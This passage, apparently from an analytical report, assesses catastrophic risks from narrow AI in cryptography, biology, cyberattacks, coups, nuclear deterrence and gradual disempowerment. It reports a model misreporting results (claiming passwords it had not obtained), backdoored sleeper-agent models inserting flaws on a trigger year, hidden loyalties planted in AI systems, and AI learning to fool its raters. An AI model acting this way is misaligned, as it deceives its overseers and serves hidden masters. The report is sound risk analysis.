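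The constants in the new method's running time are enormous. Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their verdict appeared on the same day in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of NIST's standards this way. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. The new method also gains its advantage as the components grow, whereas the standards get stronger by adding more components of the same size.

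CIRG nevertheless expects someone to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether improvements will matter for real systems. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods that rest on different mathematics. It was somewhat reassured that Anthropic had failed to find a better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers. Some of Anthropic's results also strengthened the case for lattices with less internal structure. NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

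### The weaknesses nobody has published

More seriously, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies revealed on December 2 that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid, and told journalists it was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

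Nobody with direct knowledge has publicly named the affected methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's instructions that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. He thinks RSA might work as a stopgap. Soghoian (2026) collects other clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve was broken. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings and calls the move a strategic priority, not an emergency.

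Both men could be right, because cryptographers call a method broken when an attack beats the best one they had expected, even if nobody has the computing power to carry it out. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve with ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be over 200 million times faster, but would still take 40,000 years on a cluster that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. An attack of 2⁸⁰ steps would take the same cluster two weeks. Outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

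On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) saying that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so they have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also moved up the conversion of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

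VandeHei also reports that the US government had asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. A day later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The NSA is also considering rules for future work that could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules might limit what commercial users of AI can do to find weaknesses.

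A pause in this research would leave attackers with no result to steal, but it would also give defenders less warning if someone else found the same weakness. Two companies had already found weaknesses independently. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian agrees, and points out that nobody outside the intelligence community knows whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses. Keeping the details secret until people have replaced the vulnerable systems is much easier to justify than pausing the research.

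### Why code-breaking may help defenders

Defenders against most kinds of attack must keep up indefinitely, but in cryptography they can win outright by switching to a method based on a problem that really is hard. The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks this is an ideal time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is choosing its new methods now. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he hopes that the methods that survive AI's attacks will deserve more confidence than any before them, though this depends on AI not breaking all the new methods.

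Attackers have the advantage during the switch to new encryption because they can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. A message is already at risk if it must stay secret for longer than it takes a practical attack to arrive. For example, a medical record that should stay private for 30 years is at risk from an attack that arrives in ten, and changing the encryption next year can't protect copies made this year. Digital signatures are different because a forger can use the attack only after it exists, so an organization can avoid forgeries by replacing its signatures before then.

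The main bottlenecks are practical rather than mathematical. An attacker needs the intercepted messages and perhaps a great deal of computing power. Defenders need to find and replace old encryption in millions of devices, some of which nobody has updated for years. Soghoian warns that a rushed conversion could take important systems offline. Checking AI's claims also takes skilled people. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can test a complete attack by running it, but a modest speed-up needs a proof, and experts must still check that the proof is about the right statement.

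Fear does damage too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week of warnings, though no bank account had been emptied.

A sudden, practical break of widely used encryption could be one of the most expensive events in history. Thieves could read private messages, impersonate banks and forge software updates. But the break would be very unlikely to end civilization by itself, because banks and governments could distribute keys in person, at great expense, and use ciphers such as AES that don't depend on the same mathematical problems. The worst outcomes would be indirect, such as a war between states that could no longer trust their own communications.

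### Biology: good answers and clumsy hands

A single successful biological attack could kill more people than an attack of any other kind, because a contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. The evidence on AI's contribution is also hardest to interpret in biology. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the help is large.

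Written tests suggest that AI could help attackers acquire biological weapons. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities, got 22.1% right on average, while OpenAI's o3 got 43.8%. In Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 the same year, small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people who had the model scored much higher on average than plans by people who had only the internet.

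Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those in work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions answered correctly | 22.1% (experts) | 43.8% (o3 alone) |
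| Average score for a written plan | 25% | 63% |
| Novices who finished the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Novices who succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Only about five people in one group and four in the other finished the core tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about rare successes and would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The group with AI did better at four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI worsened performance, to 2.62.

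A modest gain at each step could add up. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each. He finishes the project about 1% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 56%, he finishes about 5.5% of the time. But the steps may not be independent, and most novices may always fail at one particular step, such as keeping cells alive.

The sceptics' best point is that people have rarely been stopped by a lack of written instructions. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and its attempts at biological attacks still failed. Much of the skill is manual, and people learn it by making mistakes while an expert supervises. AI can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, so it might replace some of that supervision. The trial suggests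 that the models of mid-2025 didn't replace much of it. Today's models are far more capable, so the result is a weak guide to what novices could do now.

Experts already have the laboratory skills, and for them the greater change may come from models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used such models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. That success rate is low, but a good laboratory can test hundreds of designs. These viruses are harmless to people, and the developers of the underlying model had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. The work still required specialists, equipment and a well-understood natural virus to start from.

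This kind of model fits the narrow scenario because it has no plans and could not hold a conversation, yet can propose genomes that no person would have thought of. A novice could do almost nothing with it, but it might save a state laboratory or a skilled insider years of searching. The number of capable people with bad intentions therefore matters more than the number of people with a chatbot.

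Defenders can use the same tools, but not always as quickly as attackers. Companies that make DNA to order check customers' orders against lists of dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) used AI to produce over 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers. The screening programs missed many of these versions. After their makers improved them, the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. The defenders repaired the weakness before publishing it, much as the cryptographers hope to do.

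Once a disease is spreading, the attacker has the advantage. If cases double every five days, they grow about a millionfold in 100 days, so even a vaccine designed in an afternoon and ready in 100 days would come late. That delay depends mainly on trials, manufacturing and delivery, which better AI speeds up only a little. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and early detection offset much of the attacker's advantage if they are in place beforehand, because they work against many diseases and don't require anyone to guess the attacker's design.

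An engineered pandemic could plausibly kill many millions of people. Causing extinction would be much harder, because the disease would have to reach isolated groups, get past every quarantine and remain deadly as it evolved. Still, an existential catastrophe without a general agent is easier to imagine in biology than in the other two fields. The probability looks small, and no existing trial comes close to measuring it.

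### Cyberattack: how much people still direct

Anthropic has published the best-documented cases of hackers using AI in real attacks. In August 2025 it described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, and to write extortion demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal also used the agent to help decide which data to take and how to frighten each victim.

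*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a second, more automated campaign, which Anthropic attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a system around Claude and directed it at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

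Those figures show how much partial autonomy reduces the human time an attack needs. If a person has to make six decisions per intrusion and each decision takes 20 minutes, one intrusion takes two hours of that person's time, and 30 targets take 60 hours, or less than two working weeks. A human team doing all the work itself would need many times as many hours.

Sceptics have good answers to this case. The attackers succeeded against only a small number of targets and relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Other security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to verify its account. Bengio and colleagues make clear that the main source of evidence on such campaigns is AI companies, which also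 sell AI for defence. Criminals have long succeeded with stolen passwords and deceptive emails, which require no superhuman ability.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities at first. By then, agents in OpenAI's tests had attacked Hugging Face without any person choosing the target. So attacks no longer strictly require human direction, though the known campaigns by criminals and spies still depended on it.

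Official forecasts have become more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an August letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of underinvestment in technology. These are warnings, not records of attacks, and many of the letter's signatories sell security. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the signatories' view that there is also a "defenders' window" in which AI can help repair weaknesses that have built up for years.

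Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders act on what it finds. Suppose attackers take 30 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and a hospital takes 60 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 59 days. If AI also helps the hospital test and install the patch in ten days, the exposure shrinks to nine.

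Defenders have better prospects with new software, because its developers can search it before anyone else sees it. If they find and fix 90% of the flaws, and an attacker's tool independently finds 90% of those that remain, the attacker can still find 9% of the original number. That is 90 flaws if the program began with 1,000, and probably one at most if it began with ten. Defenders do better when both sides use the same model, because the attacker's copy will tend to miss the same flaws as the developer's. Giving defenders the strongest model first increases their advantage.

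Old equipment is the defenders' greatest weakness. A water company may run machinery whose maker no longer exists, leaving no one to write fixes for it. Attackers also face obstacles: a thief has to turn stolen data into money without being caught, and someone who wants to damage a power station has to learn how that particular station works. Operators can often switch to manual control, and engineers can restore computers from backups.

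For these reasons, a cyberattack alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction. But a long blackout over a large region could kill many people, especially if it stopped hospitals and water supplies. Simultaneous attacks could overwhelm the engineers who repair such systems, and AI makes these attacks easier because one small team can direct many of them. The number of trained repair crews, spare transformers and working backups would then matter more than anyone's skill at finding flaws.

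## Concentrated power and war between states

Rulers, generals and company heads already have the money, staff and legal authority that most criminals lack. In 2021, Richard Ngo considered what harm could come from narrow AI with no goals of its own. He ended by asking, among other questions, what would make global totalitarianism or war between great powers more likely. He called his thoughts "very speculative" and said he was mainly trying to get a feel for a subject that few people had explored.

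### Rulers who need fewer people

Ngo thought that powerless people in the past owed their protection mostly to the conscience of elites, backed by public opinion, and only sometimes to their own bargaining power. Britain, for example, ended the slave trade even though doing so cost it a great deal. That protection could weaken if elites stopped needing the public. AI might make the skills most people can sell nearly worthless, as engines did with the strength of horses.

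Ngo doubted that inequality alone would do lasting damage, because the world would be much richer and poor people could vote for a share of the wealth as long as they kept about as much political power as they have now. He worried more about totalitarianism. The more a ruler can rely on AI to stay in power, the smaller the ruling group can be, and in the extreme case one immortal dictator might control the world. He thought this more likely if AI progressed rapidly.

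Ngo's reassurance about inequality depends on people keeping their political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could lose it. The paper starts from the fact that anyone seizing power has so far needed help from many others, who could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but commandos refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

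A plot that needs fewer helpers is much more likely to stay secret. If each person a plotter approaches has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, a plot that needs 50 people has an 8% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has a 60% chance.

The most direct way for a leader to need fewer people is to replace them with machines that obey that leader whatever the order. Narrow tools could do some of these people's work. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people in a country of 16 million and still couldn't listen to every telephone call. If each person in a country that size spoke and wrote 10,000 words a day, and a language model could read a million words for ten cents, reading all of those words would cost $16,000 a day. Armed drones could guard a palace or break up a crowd.

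But a government also has to collect taxes, run hospitals, settle quarrels between ministries and respond when a province stops cooperating. Replacing the people who do these things would take AI that can run whole organizations. In the narrow scenario, officials could still go on strike, although the ruler might learn who was organizing the strike before it began. Narrow tools would therefore help an existing dictator more than someone trying to become one.

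Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about hidden loyalties. A developer, or a spy on its staff, could train a system to secretly serve one person while behaving normally for everyone else. A simple version needs no agency, because a person decides when to signal the system. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that such a signal can work by training a model to write sound code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so a hidden loyalty in part of a drone fleet might be enough to seize power.

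In a more ambitious version, AI systems that build their own successors pass the loyalty on, then wait for a chance to act on it. They would need something close to general agency to recognize that chance and coordinate a seizure of power without instructions.

Exclusive access to the strongest systems fits the narrow scenario best. A president or company head might let only a small circle use the AI that is best at hacking, designing weapons or breaking codes. The circle would do the planning itself, and could use the AI to read its opponents' messages or disable their communications. Its advantage would last only until a rival caught up, which may not take long, since two companies found the encryption weaknesses of 2026 independently. Even while the advantage lasted, breaking into a ministry's computers would not make the ministry's staff obey the circle.

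Restricting access, the usual defence against misuse, can add to this danger. Limiting a hacking model to a few trusted users keeps it from criminals, but it also gives those users exclusive access, which is dangerous if they all answer to one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several independent bodies to share access so that they can check one another.

### Whether AI could find every missile

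Ngo wrote little about war, but he noted that AI might make countries less sure that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. He also pointed out that nuclear weapons are easy enough to build that rivals can deter each other, but hard enough that most countries don't have them. A much more powerful weapon that was also cheap would upset that balance.

Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the threat to this capability with the careers charity 80,000 Hours in March 2026. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles launched in retaliation. All three involve tasks that suit narrow AI.

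| Part of the second strike | How AI could help an attacker | What a defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to pick out faint traces | Play recordings of submarines as decoys, jam sensors |
| Missiles on trucks | Search satellite images and intercepted signals to narrow down locations | Hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, drive faster |
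| Missiles in flight | Tell warheads from decoys, design cheaper interceptors | Launch more missiles and decoys, from unexpected directions |
| Command networks | Find flaws in software, delay orders | Use separate networks and deep bunkers, give submarine captains orders in advance |

An attacker needs nearly everything to work at once. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and 100 missile trucks, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each truck. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 22% chance of destroying them all, and one surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances may not be independent, since a method that finds one submarine might find them all. But nobody can rehearse such an attack, so a leader would have to risk the country on an untested system.

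Codebreaking might help an attacker by revealing where forces are or letting it forge orders. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's encryption warning of December 2026 covered military networks. Even completely breaking a country's encryption might not stop retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter in which the prime minister may tell the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed.

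Strategists disagree about whether destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal would matter. Many academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal is pointless because the rest would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could make a first strike more tempting even if it never found every missile.

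*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest case that deterrence could fail. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender can't keep up. If AI did most of the engineering, the leading country could afford huge fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in space. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

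His figures don't quite support the conclusion. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, but he imagines one that costs $100,000. He also shows that research, sales and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two rocket companies, so costs would fall only two- or threefold if AI did all of that work for free. Parts would get cheaper too, because much of their price pays for engineering and testing, but a hundredfold cut would still require dramatic savings in physical production. It would also require AI that was good at most kinds of engineering, a much broader system than a superhuman image analyst.

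Winter-Levy and Lalwani are therefore probably right that states will still be able to retaliate after a nuclear first strike if AI stays narrow, though they stress how uncertain this is. One proposed American missile shield might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still couldn't stop an attack by Russia.

### What frightened governments might do

A country could start a nuclear war because it wrongly believed it was about to lose its weapons. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if a country thinks a rival can find its weapons, this might undermine deterrence even if the rival cannot. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that reliably locates submarines could make a country less confident that it can retaliate.

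The sensible responses have their own risks. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers launch missiles. It may also build more missiles, as some countries are already doing. China has roughly 600 warheads and is heading for about 1,500 by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

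A frightened government might also let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger nuclear retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reaches a similar conclusion about AI built for specific tasks in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that the more a country trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to take risks with AI.

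In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine. An AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones, so it could do very well in tests and still fail in a real crisis.

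Horowitz also gives reasons for optimism. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control of them. AI that detected a launch sooner would give people more time to think. He expects the danger to be greatest when a technology is good enough to excite governments but still unreliable. If AI advances slowly, governments may never adopt it for this purpose, and if it advances quickly, it may soon become dependable. A decade of jagged AI could prolong the period when governments are eager to use AI that is still unreliable.

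### Concentrated and widely shared AI

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), varies the speed of progress separately from the number of leading developers. In the two scenarios where progress is gradual, AI research doesn't produce fully autonomous, general-purpose agents. Many developers compete in one of them and a few American firms dominate in the other, and each has two endings.

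| Ending | Who has the strongest AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A bright winter | Many firms and open-source groups | Progress stalls, useful models run on phones, and large organizations build good defences |
| Decentralised mayhem | Almost anyone, once a capable agent model is free to download | Hackers remove its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm retailers and local governments |
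| The agent economy | Five American firms, with a competitive European rival | Customers can often switch suppliers, so Europe can resist pressure from the American firms |
| Silicon blackmail | Five American firms with no serious rival | The firms threaten to leave Europe unless it weakens its laws, then begin to suspend services |

Shared AI turns out well when defences are ready before a dangerous model becomes freely available, and concentrated AI does when customers can switch to another supplier. Releasing a model too early is harder to correct than letting one firm dominate, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A government can regulate a dominant firm or fund a competitor, though the firm may fight back.

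The disaster in the shared scenario also begins when a new model works reliably for much longer than earlier ones, so AI is already becoming less narrow by then. In the concentrated scenario, no firm tries to overthrow a government, but a president who took control of one of the five firms would have exclusive access to its best systems and a chance to plant hidden loyalties in products that millions of people use.

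CFG's dates no longer look plausible, since AI progress flattens by late 2026 in its account of shared AI. The scenarios are more useful for comparing ways to distribute AI than for predicting what AI will be able to do.

### More rivals and more time

Optimists expect a world with narrow AI to have more competitors, slower change and more time for institutions to respond. Competitors help prevent a coup, because a rival's AI can search for hidden loyalties and no small group keeps the best tools for long. But as CFG's concentrated scenario shows, slow progress doesn't guarantee competition, since training the best models may cost more than most companies can afford. More competitors could also make war more likely. The nine countries with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, and each hostile pair has more to fear if both sides have better surveillance.

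Change can be slow overall but sudden in one field. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that what matters is whether AI gives one country an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would notice a country filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice it using a better model to analyse satellite images it already had. Some defences, such as netting and decoys, take little time to prepare, but others take many years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America began building the first of its new missile submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031.

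Governments also have to use the extra time. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. But *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that nuclear states have held no sustained talks on how to apply that principle, and that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026.

A sudden seizure of world power would require a huge lead and AI that could replace most of a government, so the optimists are most convincing about this risk. Their case is weakest for countries where a dictator already controls the police and the telephone network. He doesn't need a coup, and a decade of slow AI progress would give him time to install cameras, train models and dismiss the officers he no longer needs.

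## Slow loss of human control without a power-seeking machine

People could lose control of their institutions even if no dictator or machine tried to take it. Companies, governments and voters might each hand more work to AI for sensible reasons, then find years later that they could no longer change course. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one way this could happen in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*.

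### Getting what you measure

Christiano's first example is a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because nobody can measure the result soon enough to learn from it. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise the satisfaction people report than to help them live well.

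Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. It can search through far more strategies than people can, but only for goals that someone can measure. This is also why AI advances first at tasks whose results people can check. Organizations that pursue measurable goals then outgrow the others.

Suppose a government pays hospitals according to how satisfied patients say they are a week after a visit. Each appointment lasts 15 minutes. A minute of reassurance adds three points to the score, while a minute of careful examination adds only one, because patients notice little of its value. A doctor who examines for ten minutes and reassures for five scores 25, while a doctor who only reassures scores 45.

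No hospital would openly adopt the second policy, but its software might test thousands of scripts and schedules, and the results might show that patients give higher ratings when doctors order fewer worrying tests or when bad news arrives after the survey. Managers would see the score rise, while some cancers might go undetected for five years.

The government could respond by rewarding early cancer diagnosis as well. Hospitals would then find more cancers early, but partly by testing healthy people, and they would treat some growths that would never have caused harm. Each fix helps for a while. Christiano fears that the system will eventually become too complicated for people to fix unaided, so officials will use AI to design the fixes and judge that AI by yet another score.

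He expects the same of police forces that suppress complaints and of laws that only seem to solve problems. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they would be getting richer and any country that held back would fall behind.

### What Ngo withdrew

In his 2021 essay that also considered totalitarianism and war, Ngo interpreted this as a story about narrow AI. In his view, competition would force institutions to use tools that had no goals of their own, and the tools' scores would gradually replace what people wanted as the goal.

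Ngo found that implausible because software that improved a police force's figures by hiding its failures would have to stop surveys from revealing them and overcome everyone who objected. It would be hard to train a narrow tool to do this, because the consequences take months to appear. An AI system that could plan it all would be an agent with bad goals, which is a more familiar danger. Ngo also doubted that the pressure would be strong enough, because voters barely examine new laws, the largest technology companies have vast cash reserves, and economies grow mainly through innovation, which is hard to measure.

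Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to limit his story to narrow AI. The systems he had in mind understand the world and can steer the future. People are the ones who work by trial and error. They can't see what a system is aiming at, so they have to choose between systems by their results, and can select only for results they can measure. Ngo had raised Facebook's news feed as an example, but Christiano thought it steered the future about as much as a toaster does, because it may increase political polarization but doesn't choose posts for that purpose. He was willing to call the systems in his story agents, and agreed informally that reasoning without agency was not the concern.

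Ngo then added a note to his essay saying that he had apparently misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed his criticism. He told Christiano that he was now much more sympathetic to the argument. They still disagreed about what AI would learn from short tasks. Ngo thought it would probably learn to follow instructions, which doesn't favour measurable goals. Christiano thought it might just as naturally learn to do whatever its instructor would rate highly, which includes fooling the instructor.

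This exchange shows that Christiano's story is not evidence that narrow AI would cause a permanent loss of control, because the story requires AI that can plan over long periods, which the narrow scenario largely rules out. Ngo gave up his reading of Christiano, but his reasons for doubting that narrow tools could do so much harm are still good. For example, the hospital's software might learn to delay bad news, but it couldn't defeat a public inquiry.

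The hospital's managers, however, do have general agency, and their pay may depend on the score, so they might lobby against the inquiry without wanting anyone to receive worse care. Narrow AI can therefore speed up the drift towards measured goals while people resist efforts to correct it. The difference from a power-seeking machine is that opponents can outvote or dismiss the managers.

They would also have more time. Another participant in the discussion asked why people couldn't keep replacing bad systems with better ones. Christiano's main answer was that change might accelerate so radically that they would run out of time. That answer is much weaker if AI stays narrow for a decade or more.

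### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument that doesn't depend on what any single AI system is trying to do. They say that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

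Kulveit and colleagues think AI could lead every government to stop depending on its citizens. If AI does most of the work, wages and household spending shrink, and taxes on AI profits replace taxes on workers. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms run by AI. Using one institution to correct another can also backfire. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on it just as it stops needing their taxes. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

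The argument depends on the assumption that AI can replace people at nearly all mental work. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with earlier technology, which automated narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic and left people to do more complex jobs. The narrow scenario would continue that older pattern. Suppose a product requires 100 tasks that take equal amounts of labour, and AI learns to do 90 of them for almost nothing. The same workers can move to the other ten and make ten times as much of the product. Their labour is now the scarce input, so their pay could rise a great deal.

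That is not a guarantee. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages first rise and then collapse before AI can do every task. The number of people employed in the remaining work also matters. If that work is nursing, repairs and negotiation, it may employ millions, and a strike would hurt. But a few thousand experts might be enough to choose research questions and approve AI's plans, and if only that work remained, the government would have little reason to please anyone else.

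| What ties institutions to people | If machines still do some work badly |
|---|---|
| Wages and spending | Holds if the remaining work employs many people, weakens if it needs only a few experts |
| Taxes | Weakens as AI profits grow, though wages still bring in revenue |
| Soldiers and police | They can still refuse orders, but surveillance needs fewer of them |
| Officials and judges | Holds for unusual cases, weakens for routine ones |
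| Making and spreading ideas | Weakens most, because AI already writes and converses well |

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks how such harms might combine. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her scenario for 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment have destroyed people's trust in institutions. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, distrustful people riot, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

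The idea can be made more precise with a simple model. Let *D* be the damage that society is carrying, *h* the new harm each year and *r* the share of existing damage that people repair each year:

*D*(next year) = *D* + *h* − *r* × *D*

Damage settles at *h* / *r*, where *h* is the new harm each year and *r* is the share of existing damage repaired each year. With 5 units of new harm a year and a repair rate of 25%, damage stays at 20. If the repair rate falls to 10%, damage climbs towards 50, even though new harm stays at 5 units a year. If society collapses when damage reaches 30, that happens within four years of the fall in the repair rate. The ability to notice and fix problems therefore matters as much as the amount of new harm.

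Kasirzadeh holds that her argument also applies to narrower AI with extreme abilities in particular fields, and most of her examples don't require general agency. The economy in her scenario may require it, since AI there has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and maintains and improves itself. Her argument that the damage would be permanent is also weak. She answers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Greater connection explains why damage would spread, but it doesn't explain why nobody could repair it afterwards.

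Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for describing a slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. The accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but little that makes them better, whereas in the past people have organized, fought over new technologies and changed how they were used. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. But Jedlička's criticism is especially strong in the narrow scenario, where workers can still strike and an AI system can't organize a long campaign against them.

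### How well AI persuades

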